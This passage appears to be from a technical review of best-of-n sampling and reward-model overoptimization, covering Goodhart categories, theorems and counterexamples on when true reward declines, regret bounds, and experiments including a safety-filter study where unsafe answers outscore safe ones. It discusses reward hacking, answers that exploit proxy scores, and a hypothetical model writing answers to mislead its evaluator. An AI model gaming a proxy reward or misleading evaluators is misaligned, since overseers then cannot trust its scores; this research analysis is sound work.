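Drawing more answers helps at first because it makes a good one more likely to turn up. By n = 23, the batch almost always contains a good answer, so another draw adds little but still has a 0.5 percent chance of being an exploit. From n = 121 onward, best-of-n does worse than a single draw, and at n = 1,000 it almost always returns the worst kind of answer.

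The scores in this example are not heavy-tailed, since only three are possible. The reward model would also look excellent on an ordinary test. Among random pairs of answers that differ in quality, it ranks 94.7 percent correctly.

If exploits are ten times rarer and ordinary answers replace them, the peak in expected true reward moves only from n = 23 to n = 44. But the expected true reward at the peak rises to 0.97, and best-of-n stays better than a single draw until n reaches about 1,200. Removing most of the exploits therefore makes large budgets much safer.

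When n is large, true reward depends entirely on the answers with the highest scores. If the exploits were of average quality, true reward would fall back to about 0.55 and level off. Using 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt, Khalaf and colleagues set the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where they made true reward fall as the proxy rose. True reward under best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew. When the proxy and true reward disagreed only in the top 5 percent of responses, a gentler selection rule obtained about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n from around n = 50 onward.

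Majka and El-Mhamdi analyze a case with a continuous range of quality. True reward has a minimum of 0 and an average of 1, and worse answers tend to get larger errors, which follow a power law. As the proxy threshold rises, the average true reward of answers above it tends to the minimum. They point out that, at equal proxy scores, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Lighter tails are not worse at equal n, though, because for large n the winner's true reward averages about 2/n whatever the exponent of the power law.

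### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Researchers often sort these failures into the four categories from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The categories often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart is the winner's curse. Selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, by using Bayes' rule to correct the estimate. In best-of-n with equally noisy scores, the correction shrinks every score by the same proportion, so it corrects the estimate of the winner's quality but doesn't change which answer wins.

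Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The proxy may be a simplification that fits ordinary cases but fails far from them, as a straight line fits only a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can measure and the readings come out too low. The exploits in the three-kind example are cases of extremal Goodhart, because score and quality rise together until the highest scores.

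Causal Goodhart arises when someone intervenes on a system and breaks the link between measure and goal. A teacher who drills students in test-taking raises their scores without teaching them the subject. By this definition, best-of-n shouldn't produce causal Goodhart, because it selects among answers without changing how the model writes them. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely. In their example, informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model learns to favor length, and selecting by its score yields longer answers that are no better. They expected this effect to look like regressional Goodhart in their data.

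Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that exploits the proxy for its own goals. In best-of-n, that agent would have to be the reference model, writing answers designed to mislead the evaluator.

Gao and colleagues used the scheme to interpret the two terms in their formula for the true reward under best-of-n, R(d) = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The proxy reward of the chosen answers grows roughly in proportion to d, with a slope steeper than α. They interpret the difference between the two slopes as the amount of regressional Goodhart, and they attribute most of the β term, which bends the curve downward, to extremal Goodhart. In the equal-variance example above, the proxy reward grows roughly as 2d and the true reward roughly as d, so α is about 1 and β is zero.

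Some of this explanation has firm support. Independent normal noise cannot lower true reward, so the decline must have another cause. Larger reward models also have a smaller β, which fits the idea that they score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

The link between β and extremal Goodhart is a conjecture. Gao and colleagues "expect" it, but they did not measure whether the winning answers at large n were unlike the reward model's training data. Independent heavy-tailed error would also bend the curve downward, and larger reward models might make fewer extreme errors of every kind. The interpretation of α is also approximate, because a straight line in d predicted the proxy reward poorly when extended to larger n.

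### Features that reward models overrate

Yu and colleagues show what a high-scoring bad answer can look like. In one grade-school problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. One response correctly calculated that David does 100 pounds, but gave Raymond half of David's amount instead of half of Sarah's, so its final answer was 50 pounds instead of 100. The response was long, used numbered steps, and ignored the instruction about how to present the final answer. The reward model scored it higher than 99.8 percent of the responses it scored. This is one hand-picked case, but other studies have found reward models that give higher scores to the same surface features.

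Length is the best-known feature that reward models can overrate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also lists bullet points and jargon, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds paragraph breaks and bold text. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models for seven superficial biases, including preferences for assertive, flattering and authoritative-sounding answers. Another of its tests uses pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, and the longer one is at least 1.3 times as long and at least as heavily formatted.

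These preferences differ between reward models, and even length does not always raise the score. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math. For each question, the models scored an incorrect answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. An older model did no better than chance at choosing the unpadded correct answer over the incorrect one, but it usually chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, were more likely to reject a correct answer if it was wordy.

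The bias toward confident answers was more consistent. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five models scored wrong answers higher without this phrase than with it. When the phrase came before the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average.

A bias of this kind makes best-of-n decline at large n only if the answers with the most extreme length or confidence are also worse than the rest. If long answers get a small bonus but are as good as short ones on average, the bonus behaves like noise. Gao and colleagues suggest that the bias can become harmful when longer answers are better throughout the training data. The reward model then learns to always score longer answers higher, and best-of-n selects answers so long that extra length no longer makes them better.

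The overrated features also tend to occur together. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model by reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. The answers became shorter but overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Best-of-n could also replace one bias with another, since it relies on the same kind of score. Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish removing a bias from shifting it to another feature, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer. They recommend measuring the length, confidence and flattery, as well as the correctness, of the answers that best-of-n or training actually produces.

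## Do the theorems show that the decline must come?

No theorem shows that the decline must come for real reward models, though it must come eventually for any reward model whose very highest-scoring answers are worse than those scored just below them. The theorems describe which shapes the curve can take and how much best-of-n can lose in the worst case. One of them, which has "inevitability" in its title, is false as stated, although a narrower version is true.

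### Four possible curves

Let u again be the share of the reference model's output that scores below a given answer, and let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at that rank. The winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the average true reward of best-of-n is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The shape of V therefore depends only on Q. In a theorem they titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", Khalaf and colleagues claim that for any bounded, nonnegative true reward, V either moves in one direction only or has exactly one turning point. Even if this were right, it would not make a decline inevitable, because one of the four cases they list is a curve that never falls.

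Tasks with right and wrong answers provide a simple example of each case. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers a reward model whose scores for correct answers and for wrong answers each follow a normal distribution. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more widely spread scores, accuracy rises and then falls, because the highest score in a large enough sample is likely to belong to a wrong answer. The same reasoning gives the conditions for the other three cases.

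| Name of the case | True reward as n grows | Scores of correct answers, compared with wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises throughout | Higher average, spread at least as wide |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | Higher average, narrower spread |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises | Lower average, wider spread |
| Immediate decline | Falls throughout | Lower average, spread no wider |

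The same paper estimates where the turn comes in the second case. The best of n normal scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. Setting this equal for correct answers (c) and wrong answers (w) gives

n = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

If correct answers score 1 point higher on average, with standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the formula gives a turning point near n = 7. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, the turning point is near n = 3,000. The formula only approximates the peak, because it gives the n at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one. It also ignores how many of the n answers are correct, and wrong answers catch up sooner when correct ones are rare. Still, a modest change in the reward model could move the start of the decline from a few samples to thousands.

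### A curve with two turning points

The claim that V has at most one turning point is easy to test. Suppose true reward is 1 for answers with u between 0.5 and 0.9, 1 again for those with u above 0.999, and 0 for the rest. This reward is bounded and never negative, as the theorem requires. Best-of-n then has an average true reward of

V(n) = 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| n | Average true reward |
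|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.07 |
| 45 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 |

The curve peaks at n = 3, falls to its lowest point at n = 45, and by n = 934 has risen above its earlier peak. It has two turning points, so the theorem is false as stated. Replacing the sudden jumps in the reward with steep ramps would barely change these numbers, so the jumps are not the cause.

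The proof in the paper's appendix adds no assumption that excludes this example. It treats n as continuous and writes the slope of V as the average of the true reward times (1/n + log u) over the winners of best-of-n. The factor in parentheses is negative for low u and positive for high u, so the product changes sign only once. The proof then uses a theorem of Karlin's that if a function of u changes sign once, its average over the winners changes sign at most once as n grows.

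But Karlin's theorem requires the function to stay the same as n changes, and this one doesn't. The factor crosses zero at u = 0.37 when n = 1, at 0.90 when n = 10, and at 0.999 when n = 1,000.

A corollary in the same paper also fails. It assigns each problem to one of the four cases using only the slope of true reward among the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring answers, but whether a second draw helps depends on all of Q. Suppose true reward climbs from 0 to 1 over the lowest-scoring tenth of answers, then falls steadily back to 0 at the top. By the corollary, average true reward should rise and then fall as n grows. But it drops from 0.50 for a single draw to 0.37 for best-of-2, so selection does harm from the start.

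### When a single peak does follow

The theorem becomes true if Q itself has at most one turning point. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves this for the most important case, in which true reward rises with the proxy score up to some rank and then falls.

To see why, think of Q as a staircase with many small steps up and down. A step at rank u affects the result of drawing one more answer only if the first n answers all rank below u and the new one ranks above it. This has probability uⁿ(1 − u), so

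V(n + 1) − V(n) = the sum, over all steps, of (size of step) × uⁿ(1 − u),

where steps down count as negative. Each time n grows by one, the weight of a step shrinks by the factor u. Steps at high ranks therefore lose weight more slowly than steps at low ranks. If all the steps up come before all the steps down, the balance moves steadily toward the steps down. Once an extra draw stops helping, it never helps again.

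In the example with two turning points, the gain from one more draw is

0.5 · 0.5ⁿ − 0.1 · 0.9ⁿ + 0.001 · 0.999ⁿ.

The first term outweighs the loss for n = 1 and 2. The second term makes the total negative from n = 3 to n = 44, and after that the third term is the largest. Karlin's theorem does apply to this way of writing the gain, because the steps don't change with n. V can therefore have no more turning points than Q.

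A single-peaked Q may be a reasonable assumption for one prompt, but published curves usually average over many. As *Whether or Where?* notes, an average of single-peaked curves can have several turning points, for example if easy prompts peak early and hard ones late. The example above could come from two prompts, one where the correct answers have u between 0.5 and 0.9, and a harder one where only the top-scoring answer in a thousand is correct. Accuracy on the first prompt rises and then falls, while accuracy on the second only rises. Their average is exactly half the curve in the table. This matters for methods that assume a single peak when searching for the best n, such as Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune.

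The proof also shows that a decline is certain if Q falls strictly over some final stretch of ranks, however short, because the peak then comes at a finite n. But that n, or any noticeable loss after it, may be far beyond a realistic budget. Suppose true reward is 1 for the better-scoring half of the answers, except for the top one in a million, which get 0 like the lower half. The peak comes at n = 19, but most experiments would never detect the guaranteed decline, because average true reward is still 0.99 at n = 10,000 and doesn't drop to one half until about n = 693,000.

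### A bound on what best-of-n can lose

Huang and colleagues ask how far best-of-n can fall short of a better way of answering. They compare it with a comparison policy, which can be any other probability distribution over answers to the same prompt, whether or not anyone could build a model that produces it. The regret of best-of-n is the comparison policy's average true reward minus that of best-of-n. Their bound on the regret depends on two quantities.

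The first is ε², the average squared difference between the proxy reward and the true reward over answers from the reference model. Unlike the pairwise training described earlier, this measure requires the two rewards to be on the same scale.

The second is the coverage coefficient C. It is based on the ratio of an answer's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the reference model. C is the average of this ratio over the comparison policy's own answers. If a tenth of the reference model's answers are correct, and the comparison policy produces only those, in the same proportions, each is ten times as likely as under the reference model, so C = 10. A policy identical to the reference model has C = 1.

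If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret is at most a constant times

C · log(1/ε)/n + √(n·ε²),

provided that n is at least a constant times C · log(1/ε).

The first term is the loss from drawing too few answers. The proof uses a hypothetical second selector that has access to the comparison policy and approximates it using the same n draws. It accepts each draw with a probability proportional to the ratio of the answer's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the policy that generated it, up to a cap. A low cap underrepresents answers with high ratios, and a high cap raises the chance that the selector accepts nothing. With a well-chosen cap, the total loss is about C · log(1/ε)/n. Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring answer in the batch, so its proxy reward is at least as high as the second selector's.

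The second term is the cost of trusting those scores. Let e(u) be the average amount by which the proxy overestimates answers at rank u. The winner's average overestimate is the integral of e(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral of a product of two functions is at most the square root of the product of the integrals of their squares. The integral of e(u)² is at most ε², and the integral of (n·uⁿ⁻¹)² is n²/(2n − 1). So the winner's average overestimate is at most

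ε · n/√(2n − 1),

which is never more than √(n·ε²), and is about 0.71 times that for large n.

This limit is often far above the actual error. The error reaches the limit only if e(u) is proportional to uⁿ⁻¹, which means that nearly all the error is in roughly the top 1/n of the answers. In the earlier example with independent normal noise of variance 1, the winner of best-of-1,000 is overestimated by 2.29 on average, while the limit is 22.4. True reward rises throughout that example, even though the limit grows without end.

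### Choosing n from the bound

As n grows, one term falls and the other rises. Ignoring the logarithm, they are equal when n is about (C/ε)^(2/3), where the regret bound is about 2(C·ε²)^(1/3). If C = 10 and ε = 0.01, a typical error of one percentage point, the terms are equal at an n of about 100, and the bound is about 0.2.

| n | C/n | ε√n | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
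| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 159 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The terms balance at n = 100, and the sum is smallest at n = 159. These values illustrate the tradeoff but aren't a reliable guide to choosing n, because restoring the logarithm moves the balance point to about 280 and the unspecified constants could move it further. The bound is also weak unless the reward model is extremely accurate. With ε = 0.1, the smallest possible sum is about 0.9, and the regret can't exceed 1 anyway.

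For some comparison policies, Huang and colleagues prove a better bound. It uses the largest ratio between the two policies instead of the average, and its first term shrinks exponentially, as exp(−n/C). For the example policy that writes only correct answers, every ratio is the same, so the largest is also 10. Leaving out constants again, best-of-46 has a bound of about 0.08. The gap between the two bounds matters most in open-ended tasks, where a comparison policy may heavily favor a few excellent answers.

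### What the worst cases prove

A rising upper bound does not show that the regret itself rises, so Huang and colleagues also prove lower bounds. For any n, they construct a problem on which best-of-n has a regret of about √(n·ε²), up to logarithmic factors. They choose n before building the problem, so the problem can differ for each n.

One of their constructions has only three possible answers. With n = 1,000, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, it looks like this:

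| Answer | Share of draws | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 89.95% | 0 | 0 |
| Best | 10% | 1 | 0.98 |
| Overrated | 0.05% | 0.68 | 1 |

The overrated answer is so rare that its large error adds little to ε². But a batch of 1,000 answers contains it 39 percent of the time, and best-of-n then returns it. The following results are for the same problem with different values of n.

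| n | Average true reward | Regret | √(n·ε²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 62 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 3.16 |

Performance does decline after n = 62, but the regret levels off at 0.32. The construction for n = 10,000 is a different problem, whose overrated answer is rarer and worse, and best-of-10,000 has a regret of about 0.39 on it. The growing lower bound therefore connects bad points from many different problems and does not describe the regret curve of any one of them.

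Huang and colleagues also prove that no method of selecting answers can guarantee a regret much below √(C·ε²). For every n, they construct a problem with a small C on which best-of-n has a regret of about ε^(2/3), which is much larger than ε when ε is small. They conclude that best-of-n is suboptimal even when n is tuned with knowledge of C and ε, and they propose a regularized algorithm that reaches that limit.

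The construction uses an infinite list of answers. Each is a quarter as likely as the one before it under the reference model, but about half as likely as the one before it under the comparison policy. The later answers are therefore valuable but very hard to find by sampling. Here too the problem may depend on n, so the theorem rules out setting n from C and ε alone. It leaves open whether measuring the true-reward curve for a particular problem would let someone find an n that works well.

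### Counting wins instead of average reward

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion by changing the goal to win rate, the chance that the chosen answer has a higher true reward than a fresh draw from the reference model, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model by its pairwise error, roughly the share of random pairs of answers that it puts in the wrong order. A pair tied under one reward but not the other counts as half an error.

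Pairwise error measures suit best-of-n because doubling every proxy reward changes neither the pairwise error nor the answer selected, although it does change the squared error. They also suit reward models, which usually learn from comparisons. Sriraman and Block question whether a numerical true reward exists when people have only compared answers.

Their bound again has two parts. The part due to misplaced trust in the scores is about n·p, up to a logarithm, where p is the pairwise error. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely as the reference model does. So if the reward model misorders 1 in 1,000 random pairs, it misorders at most 20 in 1,000 when best-of-20 chose one of the answers in each pair.

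The other part measures how much of the comparison policy is out of reach, meaning how much of its probability exceeds M times the reference model's, where M is a cap. If the comparison policy writes only the tenth of the reference model's answers that are correct, this amount is 1 − M/10 up to M = 10 and zero beyond that. In the bound, M is n divided by log(1/p), so drawing more answers raises the cap.

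Sriraman and Block also prove that no selection method can guarantee a regret in win rate much below the smallest value of M·p plus the excess above the cap. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n matches this limit up to a logarithmic factor. A separate result shows that every method needs roughly M draws on some problems, even with a perfect reward model, so best-of-n's sample count is about as small as possible. "Optimal" here means that no other method has a substantially better worst-case guarantee. Best-of-n can still choose badly on some problems, and its optimality doesn't make a poor reward model safe.

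Large n can still hurt, because the first part of the bound grows with n. The earlier example of ordinary answers, good answers and rare exploits shows that this harm can occur even though the reward model misorders only 1 percent of random pairs. The win rate of best-of-n against a fresh draw rises from 50 percent at n = 1 to 81 percent at n = 23, then falls to 1 percent at n = 1,000. Sriraman and Block acknowledge the problem and propose a variant of best-of-n whose guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows.

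### What the two frameworks disagree about

Both papers analyze the same procedure, and Adam Block is an author of both. Both conclude that best-of-n needs a well-chosen n and that too large an n can do harm. Sriraman and Block say that their result does not formally contradict the earlier one, but they suggest that the suboptimality comes from the earlier paper's assumptions rather than a basic flaw in best-of-n.

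When answers are simply right or wrong, the win rate is one half plus half the gain in accuracy over the reference model, so maximizing one maximizes the other. Huang and colleagues expect well-tuned best-of-n to be close to optimal on such tasks, because every correct answer can have the same ratio.

The disagreement is over whether the size of a difference matters on tasks where quality varies by degree. Suppose a selector's answer is slightly better than a fresh draw nine times out of ten and dangerously wrong the tenth time. Its win rate is 90 percent, but its average true reward may be far below the reference model's. The hard cases in the earlier paper also rely on rare, large differences. In those cases, rare answers have high true reward, and missing them lowers average reward a lot but win rate very little.

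Squared error and pairwise error can also each be misleading. If a reward model adds noise of 0.01 to answers whose true rewards differ by less than 0.005, its squared error is tiny, but it often puts these answers in the wrong order. Another reward model might rank every answer perfectly but on the wrong scale. Its squared error would be huge, yet best-of-n would make no mistakes with it. These cases suggest that pairwise error is the more relevant measure for best-of-n. However, Sriraman and Block prove that if rewards have no upper limit, the loss in average reward can be arbitrarily large even when the pairwise error is close to zero.

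Win rate is a natural goal for a chatbot whose developers want people to prefer its answers, while average reward is safer if a rare bad answer could do serious damage. Even for chatbots, the optimality result is strongest when the opponent is the reference model itself, but developers often compare answers with those of a stronger model, such as GPT-4. Sriraman and Block extend their bound to this case, but the error term grows by a factor of L, the largest ratio between the opponent's probability for an answer and the reference model's. They consider it unlikely that a good comparison policy has a bounded ratio when answers are long. The same doubt applies to a strong opponent, and if L is very large, the bound guarantees almost nothing.

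## How large is the decline in experiments since 2024, and when is there none?

Since 2024, researchers have measured very different results from best-of-n. In one experiment, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers more than doubled accuracy on hard mathematics problems. In another, accuracy peaked at 17 percent and fell below 2 percent at n = 512. The reward model accounts for much of the difference. With the same candidates and n, changing the reward model can turn a gain into a loss.

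### Four reward models, the same answers

Huang and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They drew about 20,000 answers to each question from language models with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters, then applied best-of-n to random batches of these answers. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH, and the college mathematics and chemistry sections of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Four openly available reward models scored the answers: OASST, from the OpenAssistant project (1.4 billion parameters), Gemma-RM (2 billion), Llama-RM (3 billion) and ArmoRM (8 billion).

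The table shows how much best-of-8,192 changed accuracy, as a percentage of single-draw accuracy. For example, −12 could mean a fall from 50 to 44 percent.

| Reference model | Task | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | GSM8K | −6 | 4 | 12 | 13 |
| Phi-3-Mini | MMLU | −6 | 8 | 25 | 16 |
| Phi-3-Mini | MATH | 3 | 15 | 42 | 22 |
| Phi-3-Small | GSM8K | −3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
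| Phi-3-Small | MMLU | −4 | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| Phi-3-Small | MATH | −5 | 5 | 20 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | −12 | 22 | 58 | 64 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | −2 | 13 | 37 | 22 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | −20 | 47 | 133 | 102 |
| Llama-3-3B | GSM8K | −4 | 11 | 27 | 30 |
| Llama-3-3B | MMLU | 17 | 20 | 44 | 53 |

Best-of-8,192 did worse than a single draw in nine of the 11 rows with the OASST reward model, but better every time with the other three. Only five of the nine losses (the four on GSM8K and Mistral's on MATH) are more than two standard errors from zero. The two MMLU sections have only about 100 questions each, so their results are noisy.

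The ranking of the reward models hardly depends on which model wrote the answers. OASST comes last in every case, and Gemma-RM second to last. ArmoRM does best on GSM8K with all four reference models, and Llama-RM does best on MATH with all three that Huang and colleagues tested. Llama-RM is less than half the size of ArmoRM, so a bigger reward model is not always better.

These figures compare one large n with a single draw, so they don't measure the fall from the peak, and a positive value can come from a curve that is already falling. On GSM8K with OASST, accuracy first rose and then fell below its starting point. If Gao et al.'s formula also held for accuracy, a curve that returns to its starting point near n = 8,192 would have peaked near n = 19.

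In some of the experiments, accuracy rose across the whole range of n. Huang and colleagues suggest that the answers there were more like the ones the reward model was trained on. They also plotted the scores of all the answers that a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model gave to one GSM8K problem. With ArmoRM, the highest-scoring correct answer scored above every wrong one, so a large enough batch would always lead to a correct answer being selected. One problem cannot explain the results on the whole test set, but it shows that when n is very large, a reward model can misrank many lower-scoring answers as long as a correct one scores highest.

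This also makes measurements at large n fragile. When a batch of 8,192 answers is drawn from a pool of 20,000, the five highest-scoring answers in the pool determine the outcome about nine times in ten. The averages over 1,000 GSM8K questions are still informative, but the result for any single question depends on a handful of answers.

All three tasks have right and wrong answers. Huang and colleagues also tried 128 open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, with a GPT model as the judge, but the results were too noisy to distinguish the methods they compared.

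### A steep fall that may be partly about formatting

Yu and colleagues report some of the largest declines. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to write the answers and a different OpenAssistant reward model, built on the DeBERTa network, to score them. They tested n up to 512 on GSM8K, on 500 problems from MATH, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Task | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at n = 512 | Share of peak accuracy lost |
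|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 10% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 26% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 90% |

Unlike the previous table, this one gives the fall from the peak. It omits accuracy at n = 1, so it alone cannot show whether best-of-512 did worse than a single draw.

The peaks on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard are surprisingly low for a model that can reach 79 percent on GSM8K. Grading may be part of the reason. The GSM8K prompt included an instruction to put the final number after four hash marks, which high-scoring answers often didn't follow. Yu and colleagues note that most answers to easier problems contain the correct result, but that filtering out those in the wrong format helps. This implies that the grader marked some correct results as wrong.

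The length limit could cause a similar problem, because some answers may have been cut off before reaching a result. The model could write at most 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) on GSM8K and 1,024 on the other two tasks. The reward model tended to give long answers higher scores, so a larger n would make both problems worse.

The 1.7 percent accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard is especially hard to explain by bad reasoning alone, because many of the questions have only a few possible answers and guessing should do better. When Yu and colleagues ignored the reward model and chose the answer that looked most like the model's usual answers to GSM8K problems, accuracy at n = 512 was 22.1 percent. The batches therefore contained many answers that the grader would accept, but the reward model scored other answers higher.

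Ignoring an instruction is a real fault, so selecting for it still counts as overoptimization. The table probably overstates how much the reasoning got worse, but some of it did. In a loan problem from the paper's appendix, for example, someone owes 100 dollars at 2 percent interest a month and pays after three months. A high-scoring answer treated the monthly rate as a yearly one, also made an arithmetic mistake, and arrived at 105 dollars. An answer with the correct total, 106 dollars, got a low score.

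Yu and colleagues also tested two Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, released in 2025, with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters. Accuracy on GSM8K again rose and then fell, and both models did worse than the OpenAssistant model. Accuracy can therefore decline at a few hundred samples even with a recent reward model, at least if the model is small.

### When a safety filter comes first

Many systems use a safety model to reject answers it considers unsafe and a reward model to rank the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies how the errors of these two models combine.

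The filter lets some unsafe answers through, and the reward model may rank one of them first. Drawing more answers makes such an answer more likely to appear, even though the filter is no less accurate.

Two evaluators can fail this way even if both are very accurate on average. Wachi and colleagues construct an example with two possible answers, where the unsafe one has probability ε. As ε shrinks toward zero, so do the average errors of the safety score and the reward score, but best-of-n still returns the unsafe answer with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this probability reaches 95 percent at about 30,000 draws.

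They then tested the procedure on real models. They collected 893 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, set 179 aside for calibration, and sampled 256 answers per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and Beaver, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, ranked those that passed. A separate classifier labeled the chosen answer safe or unsafe.

The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1 percent at n = 1 to 13.4 percent at n = 256. An unsafe answer is returned either when every answer that passed the filter is unsafe or when an unsafe answer outscores the safe ones that passed. Only the first can happen at n = 1. At n = 256, the first accounted for just 1.6 of the 13.4 percentage points, and unsafe answers outscoring safe ones accounted for almost all the rest.

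Replacing Beaver with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model reversed the trend. The candidates, the filter's decisions and the safety labels stayed the same, but the unsafe share fell to 6.8 percent at n = 256. Ranking accounted for 5.3 points, compared with 11.7 with Beaver.

| At n = 256 | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Only unsafe answers passed the filter | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe answer outscored the safe ones | 11.7% | 5.3% |
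| All unsafe answers returned | 13.4% | 6.8% |

(The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

This is strong evidence that the reward model caused the difference. The absolute rates are less certain, because the safety judge was a model and could make mistakes. They are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the prompts were adversarial. When Wachi and colleagues repeated the test with a different safety filter, ranking again produced more unsafe choices as n grew, but the overall increase was smaller.

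With Beaver, a GPT model's quality ratings, which penalized unsafe and unresponsive answers, also fell as n grew, while Beaver's own scores rose. The Skywork result may not hold for larger budgets, because a few unsafe answers in a batch of 10,000 could still outscore every safe one.

### Curves that keep rising

The best-known result without a reported decline comes from a much stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that the model scored 84.8 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and 96.5 percent on the physics questions alone. It used as much computing power as 256 independent samples, and a learned scoring model helped choose the answer.

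Anthropic also compared the scoring model with a majority vote and found that the scoring model kept improving results after voting had stopped doing so. A learned evaluator can therefore still be useful at a budget where several small ones have failed. However, the comparison covers only one test and a budget of 256 samples, whereas accuracy in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment rose until n = 400 before it fell. The post doesn't explain how Anthropic trained the scoring model, so other researchers cannot tell which of its features mattered. The method was experimental and was not part of the released product.

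Other rising curves come from experiments with a gold reward model. *APLOT* (2025) presents a new way to train reward models. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter proxies on 40,000 comparisons, then used them to choose among two Qwen models' answers to 300 prompts unlike those in the training data. A 27-billion-parameter gold model scored the chosen answers. The gold score rose throughout the tested range with the new training method, but not with the standard ones. This is weaker evidence than a test with an answer key because the gold model may share some of the proxies' errors.

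A similar experiment shows why researchers cannot rely on the proxy reward to tell whether a curve is good. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), three reward models each selected answers to 1,000 prompts, with n up to 405. The model trained in the standard way gave its chosen answers the highest scores of the three, but the gold model gave those answers the lowest scores.

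Even when true reward never falls, it may rise very slowly. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* compares an imperfect reward model with a perfect chooser, whose failure rate on a given problem shrinks exponentially as n grows. With an imperfect reward model and normally distributed scores, the failure rate shrinks only about as fast as a power of n, or more slowly.

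Suppose half the answers to a problem are correct, and their scores average one standard deviation higher than those of wrong answers, with the same spread. Best-of-100 is then wrong about 6 percent of the time, and best-of-10,000 about 1.6 percent. A perfect chooser would practically never fail with 100 answers. Accuracy that rises this slowly can look on a chart as if it has leveled off.

### Do benchmark scores predict the gains?

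People choosing a reward model usually start with its benchmark score. Most benchmarks give the model a good answer and one or more worse ones, and measure how often it scores the good one highest. This kind of accuracy is directly connected to best-of-2.

Let p be the share of a model's answers to a problem that are correct, and let a be the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. Best-of-2 succeeds if both answers are correct, or if one is correct and wins. The probability is p² + 2p(1 − p)a, and subtracting p gives the gain over a single draw:

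p(1 − p)(2a − 1).

The second draw therefore helps whenever a is above one half. With p = 0.5 and a = 0.8, it adds 15 percentage points. But at large n, the highest scores matter more than accuracy on random pairs, as in the earlier example with rare exploits.

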